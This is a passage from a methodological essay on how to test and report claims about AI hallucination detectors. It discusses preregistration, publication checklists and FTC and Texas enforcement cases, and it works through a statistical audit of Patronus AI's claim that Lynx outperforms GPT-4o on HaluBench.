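A good result in a contest run by others is usually stronger evidence for a buyer than a preregistered test run by the seller. But few contests match a buyer's task, and a seller can't arrange one each time it releases a new version. A seller could get much of the same benefit by giving the labels to an outside party, such as a university group, that scores both evaluators once and publishes the result.

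### Objections to registering a plan

One objection to fixing the plan in advance is that AI models change too fast. In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, the sceptic points out that experiments in language research are quick to run and give feedback much sooner than clinical trials do. If a plan waits months for peer review, the model it covers could well be out of use by then.

A simple dated plan takes far less time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues have found that it adds little work, especially when a project needs ethics board approval, which requires a similar description anyway. Labelling takes longer than writing the plan, but a fair test needs labels whether or not there is a plan. The plan can also refer to "the newest version available on 1 February" instead of a particular model. When the next version appears, the claimant can repeat the plan with new items, and the results will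 be easier to compare than those from two separately designed tests.

Others worry that a fixed plan leaves no room for discovery. Søgaard and colleagues describe two researchers who both expect the same method to win. Ann finds that another method is better and publishes that result, pretending she had expected it. Bob finds the same thing but keeps looking for datasets until his favourite wins. Ann's paper is misleading about what she expected, but its conclusion is much more useful than Bob's. Punishing every departure from the plan might push people like Ann to act like Bob.

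However, Ann can report the surprise as exploratory, then register a second test on new data. This works well in evaluator research because new outputs cost almost nothing to generate, although people still have to label them. The argument for flexibility is weak for advertising claims. A company may explore freely during development, but it should have a definite claim to test by the time it tells customers that its detector is better.

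Public benchmarks make it harder to register a plan in time. If a plan counts only when nobody has seen the data, each dataset can support just one preregistered study, as the sceptic in the dialogue points out. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that it is usually fine to register after the test data is public, as long as the systems' outputs and scores don't exist yet. That works for a new chatbot, but less well for a detector whose rivals already have published scores on the same benchmark, because the claimant can pick a benchmark where those rivals scored poorly. Testing on new items avoids this problem.

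The most serious objection to preregistration is that even a careful plan can use a biased benchmark. Hofman and colleagues accept that a researcher can register an unrepresentative dataset or a metric that is a poor guide to success in real use. Quotient AI could have registered every detail of its comparison on HalluMix, and its detector would still have come first because of the mix of tasks. Preregistration stops a claimant from choosing the benchmark based on the results, but the claimant can still choose it based on knowledge of how the product works.

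The plan gives rivals and buyers a chance to object before the result is known. For example, a rival's complaint that the test needs more long summaries is more convincing before the test than after the rival has lost, and the claimant can still add them. This only works if people outside the company read the plan, so the claimant should send it to the rivals and publish their objections with the results.

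A dishonest claimant can cheat more directly, by registering a plan after running the test or by registering several plans. AsPredicted lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely, so a company could file ten private plans with ten different benchmarks and reveal only the one it won. That would be no better than having no plan. Buyers should give credit only for plans that were public before the test. They should also ask for the raw outputs, whose dates are harder to fake when they come from another company's servers.

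### What to publish afterwards

Medicine has detailed standards for reporting and judging comparisons of tests. STARD-AI lists what a report on an AI diagnostic test should contain. QUADAS-C helps readers judge the risk of bias in a comparison of two or more tests, and one of its questions is whether every patient had all the tests or was assigned to one at random. Evaluator comparisons can easily meet that standard by running both evaluators on every item. In machine learning, Hofman and colleagues mention REFORMS, a checklist for studies that use models to reach scientific conclusions. It excludes research on machine-learning methods, so it doesn't cover a comparison of two detectors.

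A claimant should publish at least the following:

1. **One row per item and evaluator.** Each row should have the verdict, the score if there is one, the label and the source of the item. With these, a reader can redo the paired test, change the threshold, recalculate precision for another base rate and check each task separately. A table of averages allows none of this.

2. **The items, or a way to find them.** *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* gives the identifiers of its contests and every verdict, but not the users' conversations, which anyone can get from the original dataset. If the items are confidential, an independent person should be able to inspect them under an agreement.

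3. **Every annotator's label, with the instructions.** The final majority label hides how many items were disputed.

4. **Prompts, settings, exact versions and code.** This includes the code that turns a model's text into a verdict, where a small error can cost a rival many points.

5. **Failed and abandoned runs.** List every evaluator, dataset and prompt that anyone tried on the test items, with the score and the reason for leaving it out. If there were 20 comparisons, the reader needs to know that in order to correct for them.

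6. **The original plan and a list of departures from it.** Give the date of each change and say which results the researchers had already seen. The judge study does this for its missing judge, and also discloses that it never carried out one planned analysis.

7. **Money and ownership.** Say who paid for the test, who employs the people who ran it, and whether any of them owns shares in a company whose product took part. The same applies to whoever chose the data and wrote the labels.

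Developers may train the next models on published test items, and delaying publication only postpones the problem. A claimant who intends to repeat the test can publish all of this year's items and collect new ones next year, or keep a random part of the set private and let an outside party check whether the results on both parts agree.

### What regulators have required

Regulators have begun to ask companies for evidence behind accuracy claims. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing. Customers mostly used it to check other material, such as marketing text.

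The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% as accuracy on non-academic text that AI had generated. If the test contained only such text, the figure is the tool's sensitivity. A detector that catches 53% of AI text while rarely flagging human writing is much better than a coin toss, so an FTC official's statement that the product "did no better than a coin toss" may be unfair. The 98% claim looks unsupported either way, but the four counts would have settled how well the tool could tell AI text from human text.

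Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in August 2025. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" each time it makes or repeats the claim. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The evidence must also be sufficient given everything else that is known, so one favourable test among several bad ones would not be enough.

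The list of records Workado must keep resembles a preregistration and its results. It includes:

- test protocols, any amendments, and the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data, its sources and the share of each class
- steps taken to keep training and test data apart
- the reasons why the data suits the expected uses
- statistical analyses, including preliminary ones and tables of the four counts

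Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on a claim until five years after it last makes the claim.

The order doesn't require Workado to show these records to customers. The version described in the April analysis would have required the company to post a statement of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such section, although one of its definitions still refers to it by name. Two advocacy groups asked for compulsory testing by outsiders, but the FTC declined, saying that the order was already adequate and that a company's evidence could include independent testing. The order binds only Workado, and only for tools that detect AI-generated content, but other sellers can still use it as a good guide to the records an American regulator expects a company to have.

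In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software writes clinical documentation for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called these figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which it said was not a financial settlement. The agreement requires Pieces to disclose what such a metric means and how the company calculated it whenever it advertises one.

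The two advertised rates, 0.001% and one in 100,000, are the same. If the rate is per document, showing with 95% confidence that it is below that level would require checking about 300,000 documents and finding no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per document, this would take 25,000 hours. If the reviewers noticed only 80% of severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 375,000 documents.

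## A worked audit: Lynx against GPT-4o on HaluBench

In July 2024 Patronus AI released Lynx, a detector that checks whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. In its announcement, Patronus AI (2024) called Lynx "the first model that beats GPT-4 on hallucination tasks". The evidence was a results table by Ravi and colleagues, in which the larger version, Lynx 70B, had an average accuracy of 87.4% on HaluBench and GPT-4o had 86.5%.

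Patronus AI's documentation lists Lynx, the detector by Ravi and colleagues, as retired, and the company now makes training data and simulated environments. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled the original version, which was available when Lynx came out, to go offline for developers on 23 October, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

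Patronus AI's website still has the abstract in which Ravi and colleagues report that Lynx outperforms GPT-4o. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the two averages and calls Lynx the state of the art among open detectors.

The comparison is a good test case because Ravi and colleagues gave readers far more to check than most announcements do. They published accuracy for each dataset, the prompts, the training settings and, in an appendix, a disappointing result. They also released the test items and the models' outputs.

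### What HaluBench contains

HaluBench has 14,900 items, each with a document, a question, an answer and a label. They come from six datasets:

| Dataset | Items | Hallucinated | Source of the hallucinations | Used to train Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | About half | ChatGPT wrote them on request | No |
| RAGTruth | 900 | 160 | Models made them during ordinary use | Yes |
| FinanceBench | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | No |
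| DROP | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes |
| CovidQA | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 500 | GPT-4o altered correct answers | Yes |

For each of the last four, Ravi and colleagues treated 500 original answers as faithful. For another 500 items, they gave GPT-4o the question, document and correct answer and asked it to change the answer subtly so that it was wrong but still looked valid. In one DROP passage, the Kansas City Chiefs kick a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams".

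Ravi and colleagues built Lynx by training Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 2,400 examples, 600 from the training portion of each of four datasets. They created hallucinations using the same kind of alteration. They list FinanceBench as a source of training data in their introduction but not in their methods section, and Patronus AI's description of the released model also omits it.

GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for every training example. When an answer had been altered, its instructions described the change. Lynx could therefore learn from better explanations than GPT-4o would produce when judging the same answer without that description.

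### Recomputing the average

The next table lists the published accuracies and adds each gap between the two models with its 95% interval. The intervals treat the two models' results as separate samples because the published results table does not include the counts needed for a paired analysis.

| Dataset | Lynx 70B | GPT-4o | Gap in points | Unpaired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88.4% | 87.9% | +0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |
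| RAGTruth | 80.2% | 84.3% | −4.1 | −7.6 to −0.6 |
| FinanceBench | 81.4% | 85.3% | −3.9 | −7.2 to −0.6 |
| DROP | 86.4% | 84.3% | +2.1 | −1.0 to 5.2 |
| CovidQA | 97.5% | 95.0% | +2.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| PubMedQA | 90.4% | 82.1% | +8.3 | 5.3 to 11.3 |
| Average | 87.4% | 86.5% | +0.9 | −0.2 to 2.0 |

The average gives each dataset equal weight, so one item from PubMedQA counts as much as ten from HaluEval. Weighting every item equally reduces the gap to 0.7 points. Without PubMedQA, GPT-4o leads the average by 0.6 points. Lynx still leads if any other single dataset is left out.

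The interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, but a paired interval would exclude it if the correlation between the two models' errors were above roughly 0.36. With a correlation of 0.39, the average for Kohli's nine judges, the paired interval would run from 0.03 to 1.77 points. Anyone with the released outputs can compute the actual correlation, so the Lynx paper could have reported a paired interval without collecting more data.

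Pairing would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of datasets. The six gaps range from −4.1 to +8.3 points. If the six datasets are a sample of those a buyer might have, the interval for the average gap is −4.0 to +5.8 points. A buyer in 2024 with a new kind of document had almost no basis for predicting which model would do better.

Ravi and colleagues write that Lynx was the most accurate model on every task, but in their own table, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo both beat Lynx on RAGTruth and FinanceBench. No statistical test is needed to see that the claim is wrong. However, GPT-4o's two leads are less certain than the separate intervals suggest, because neither would remain statistically significant after a correction for six comparisons.

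The row for Claude 3 Sonnet has another error. Its six scores average 82.6%, but the printed average is 78.8%. Its scores for DROP and CovidQA, 84.3% and 95.0%, are identical to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Somebody probably copied the cells by mistake. If the printed average is right and only these two cells are wrong, the correct scores add up to about 23 points less than the table shows. The margins stated in the press release imply a third average, about 74%.

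These errors do not affect the comparison between Lynx and GPT-4o, because the averages in both rows are correct. But they show that nobody recalculated the table before publication, which would have taken only a few minutes.

### Where the lead comes from

Lynx beats GPT-4o most clearly on DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, where its average lead is 4.3 points. It trained on examples from all three, with wrong answers that GPT-4o had generated in the same way as those in the benchmark. On HaluEval and FinanceBench, which were not in Lynx's training data, GPT-4o leads by an average of 1.7 points.

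PubMedQA shows the effect of training most clearly. Three quite different general-purpose models scored within 1.4 points of each other on it: GPT-4o at 82.1%, the untrained Llama 3 70B at 82.6% and GPT-4 Turbo at 83.5%. Training raised Llama's score by 7.8 points, which accounts for nearly all of Lynx's lead over GPT-4o there.

Some of what Lynx learned may be a labelling convention of the dataset. In PubMedQA, the document is a medical abstract without its conclusion, and the original answer is the conclusion. A conclusion often goes slightly beyond the results it summarises. The evaluation prompt says to fail any answer that offers new information, so a model that follows it strictly may reject original answers that HaluBench labels faithful. Lynx was trained on 300 original PubMedQA answers labelled faithful and could learn to accept them. If this is the explanation, GPT-4o lost points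 for following the prompt. Counting how many of GPT-4o's errors on PubMedQA were false alarms would test this explanation.

Lynx 8B, the smaller version, also led on PubMedQA in HalluMix, so a company that wanted to check answers about medical abstracts had a reason to choose Lynx.

### The result on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is the only part of HaluBench that resembles ordinary use, and Lynx did badly there. Of RAGTruth's 900 answers, 740 are labelled faithful, so a program that calls every answer faithful would be right 82.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Lynx.

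The published accuracy also sets a limit on precision. An accuracy of 80.2% means 178 errors. If Lynx caught *s* of the 160 hallucinated answers, it missed 160 − *s*, and the remaining errors were false alarms:

false alarms = 178 − (160 − *s*) = *s* + 18

Lynx therefore raised more false alarms than correct flags, whatever its sensitivity. GPT-4o made about 141 errors, so the same calculation gives *s* − 19, which means more than half of its flags were correct.

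Accuracy below 82.2% does not make a detector useless, as an independent test of other models shows. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, ran several evaluators on HaluBench and published accuracy, precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. For RAGTruth, only one set of counts fits each row:

| Evaluator | Hallucinated answers caught (of 160) | False alarms (of 740) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
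|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "faithful" | 0 | 0 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Lynx 8B (version 1.1) | 39 | 49 | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 70 | 80.2% | 61.5% |
| o4-mini | 123 | 147 | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| HHEM | 83 | 53 | 85.6% | 72.4% |

OpenAI's o4-mini has the lowest accuracy but the highest balanced accuracy. It caught three times as many hallucinations as Lynx 8B. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, since later annotators found many hallucinations in RAGTruth that the original annotators had missed. A buyer would want to know whether Lynx 70B's errors are more like o4-mini's or Lynx 8B's, but its 80.2% accuracy could fit either.

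Ravi and colleagues report in an appendix that Lynx did worse on RAGTruth than the Llama model it was built from, which scored 83.8%. They then trained another version with about 2,000 more RAGTruth examples. It scored 85.8% on RAGTruth and 87.8% on average, beating GPT-4o on five of the six datasets.

The researchers changed the training after looking at test results, so this second version's scores are exploratory. To their credit, they disclosed this and kept the lower 87.4% as the headline figure. They could have tested the second version properly on a fresh set of RAGTruth-style answers.

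### Errors in the labels

People checked 50 items from each of the four datasets with altered answers. They agreed with the labels on 46 items from DROP, 45 from FinanceBench, and 48 each from CovidQA and PubMedQA, or 187 of 200 in total. The 13 disagreements suggest a label error rate of 6.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

A label error rate of 6.5% is seven times the claimed gap, though that alone does not discredit the result. By the earlier formula for shared errors, wrong labels would account for the whole 0.9-point gap if the share of them that Lynx repeated was about 7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

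This could plausibly happen when GPT-4o is told to make an answer unsupported by the document, but the document still supports the altered version. HaluBench would label that answer hallucinated anyway. Lynx trained on altered answers that all carried this label, including any failed alterations, so it may have learned to flag such answers. An evaluator that reads the document correctly would pass the answer and be marked wrong.

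However, wrong labels are unlikely to explain the result on PubMedQA. At the 4% error rate found there, even if Lynx matched every wrong label and GPT-4o matched none, wrong labels would account for 8 points, slightly less than the gap.

The largest questions about the labels concern HaluEval and RAGTruth, which together supply 73% of HaluBench's items. HaluEval alone supplies two thirds, yet none of the 200 checked items come from it. Li, Cheng and colleagues, who built HaluEval, acknowledge that its quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, reports finding "prevalent annotation errors" in both datasets, which he left out of his comparison. But he gives no count, and Cleanlab, the company whose detector did best in that comparison, hosts the study's code.

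FinanceBench has the best labels of the four altered datasets, because people annotated all 1,000 items and Ravi and colleagues used their verdicts. Lynx was also not trained on it. GPT-4o led by 3.9 points on this dataset, but the questions often require calculations and GPT-4o may have been better at those, so its lead is not a clean measure of how better labels would change the results elsewhere.

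### GPT-4o as a contestant and a source of the test

GPT-4o wrote 2,000 of the wrong answers it later had to judge, which could have lowered its score. It was prompted to make changes that were hard to notice, and it may be poor at detecting the kind of change it makes when prompted this way. It may also be too lenient towards its own wording, as some judges are towards text from models in their own family.

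Altering the answers could also have helped GPT-4o as a judge. If it misread a passage when altering an answer, it may have misread the passage again when judging, and so matched a wrong label. Even when the label was right, GPT-4o had chosen an error that it could already identify with the document in front of it.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote none of the alterations, gives a rough idea of the net effect. GPT-4o led by an average of 1.4 points on the four altered datasets and 0.6 points on HaluEval and RAGTruth, so there is no sign that it was at a serious disadvantage on its own alterations. The evidence is weak, though, because the lead ranged from −1.4 to +4.4 points across the altered datasets and both models came from the same company.

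### The prompt and the baselines

All the language models received the same prompt, without worked examples. Ravi and colleagues describe this as a way to ensure a fair comparison, but they had trained Lynx on that exact prompt with 2,400 solved cases, and GPT-4o had no such training.

Adding worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt would have been an easy remedy. In tests by Seo and colleagues, nine examples raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 3 to 4 points on a similar task. A gain one-third that size on HaluBench would have erased Lynx's lead.

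Unreadable outputs could matter as much. Llama 2 13B scored only 3.3% on HaluBench because it ignored the required format, and it scored 77.8% after training. The paper does not report how many of GPT-4o's outputs were unreadable. If 1% were unreadable and counted as wrong, that would explain nearly all of the 0.9-point gap.

Patronus AI's later documentation shows how unstable a baseline can be. It contains two sets of scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HaluBench:

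| Dataset | Patronus AI's *Lynx 2.0 Guide* | Patronus AI's main Lynx page |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 82.8% | 79.1% |
| FinanceBench | 82.4% | 69.3% |
| DROP | 81.8% | 69.7% |
| CovidQA | 88.2% | 70.8% |
| PubMedQA | 73.3% | 84.8% |

The differences range from 4 to 17 points. Patronus AI may have tested different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic released two, and it may also have changed the prompt. Either way, its choices moved a competitor's score by many times the margin it had claimed over GPT-4o. The main page also lists an overall accuracy of 83.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the six scores in that row average 76.4%. The guide has a row for the cheaper GPT-4o mini but none for GPT-4o.

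### Later tests of Lynx

No later public study reviewed here repeats the comparison between Lynx 70B and GPT-4o. Sardana tested Lynx 70B but left out its results on all four HaluBench datasets he used because he believed it had been trained on them, which was true of three.

Liu and colleagues tested the newer version of Lynx 8B. They measured accuracies within 2.5 points of Patronus AI's own on RAGTruth, FinanceBench, CovidQA and PubMedQA. On DROP they measured 64.8%, compared with 77.8% in the *Lynx 2.0 Guide*. Patronus AI's scores for its own detector seem mostly reproducible, but someone should find out why the DROP scores differ so much. Liu and colleagues were also promoting their own detector, which had a slightly higher average than Lynx 8B.

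*MAM-AI* (2026) shows how Lynx 70B behaves outside a balanced benchmark. The developers of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar ran Lynx on 2,989 of its answers, and GPT-5 then reread every answer Lynx flagged. GPT-5 judged 36% to 57% of the flagged answers to be genuine hallucinations, depending on the version of the assistant. Many of the others were refusals or incomplete answers.

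This is about what one would expect from the benchmark score when faults are less common. A detector with 87.4% sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 87.4% when half the answers are faulty, and 43.5% when a tenth are. A buyer who saw only the HaluBench average might not have expected so many false alarms.

### What the published evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that training improved Llama 3 70B as a detector. Average accuracy rose from 80.1% to 87.4%, a gain of 7.3 points (unpaired interval 6.1 to 8.5). Familiarity with the datasets cannot explain the whole gain, because accuracy on FinanceBench rose by 8.7 points without any training on that dataset. But accuracy on RAGTruth fell by 3.6 points, so the gain is in detecting altered answers. It is unclear whether Lynx was also better at finding natural hallucinations.

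The data also support the claim that Lynx does about as well as GPT-4o on these six datasets. The lower end of the interval is −0.2, so Lynx would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. This result was valuable in 2024 because a hospital or bank could download Lynx and run it on its own computers, without sending confidential documents to OpenAI. Patronus AI could have written that Lynx matched GPT-4o on average across six datasets, four of which had supplied its training examples.

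The published results do not show that Lynx is a better detector than GPT-4o. Lynx's lead could be due to chance, depends on one dataset that Lynx trained on, and is small enough that a better prompt for GPT-4o or a few unreadable outputs could reverse it. The results do not show that GPT-4o is better either.

### A study that would have settled it

Patronus AI could have run a decisive test in 2024 with fewer items than HaluBench has. The following plan first tests the claim most useful to a customer, and tests the more ambitious claim only if the first test succeeds. Because the order is fixed, neither test needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

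| Step | Plan |
|---|---|
| First claim | Lynx 70B's balanced accuracy is less than 2 points below GPT-4o's |
| Second claim | Lynx 70B's balanced accuracy is higher than GPT-4o's |
| Documents | Published after both models' training ended, from finance, medicine and one field chosen by an outside group; none from the datasets used to train Lynx |
| Answers | Written freely by models from companies other than OpenAI and Meta |
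| Labels | Three people for each item, working from written rules about inferences and outside knowledge, without seeing any verdicts |
| Setup | 500 development items for both sides; GPT-4o tried with and without worked examples; OpenAI invited to suggest a prompt |
| Failed outputs | Two retries, then counted as wrong, with the number reported |
| Analysis | Paired intervals, with answers about the same document grouped together |

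The sample size needed to compare Lynx and GPT-4o depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Lynx was wrong on 12.6% of HaluBench on average and GPT-4o on 13.5%. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one would be right on about 23% of items. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the figure is about 14%.

Natural hallucinations are also less common than altered ones. If 18% of answers are faulty, as in RAGTruth, an interval on balanced accuracy needs about 1.7 times as many items as one on plain accuracy. The number of items for an 80% chance of success is then:

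items = 7.84 × 0.14 × 1.7 / gap²

If the two models are equally good, the first claim needs about 4,700 items. People would have to label only the roughly 650 on which the verdicts differ, plus a random sample of perhaps 500 others to estimate how many answers are faulty, for a total of about 3,500 individual labels. Grouped answers would raise these numbers somewhat.

If Lynx is really 0.9 points better, proving the second claim would take about 23,000 test items. Patronus AI would have had to decide whether such a small advantage was worth proving. For most customers it would not have been, because the right to run the model privately mattered much more than one extra correct verdict in a hundred.

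A side experiment could have measured the effect of GPT-4o's role in building the test. GPT-4o would alter 500 correct answers, a model from another company would alter 500 more, and researchers would compare the gap between Lynx and GPT-4o on the two sets. If having GPT-4o alter the answers shifted the gap by 7 points or more, an experiment of this size would usually detect it.

Most of this plan is no longer possible with the original GPT-4o. The released outputs still allow a paired test, a count of unreadable answers and separate error rates for each class. People could also relabel the items on which the two models differ, which would show how much of the 0.9-point difference remains once the labels are corrected.
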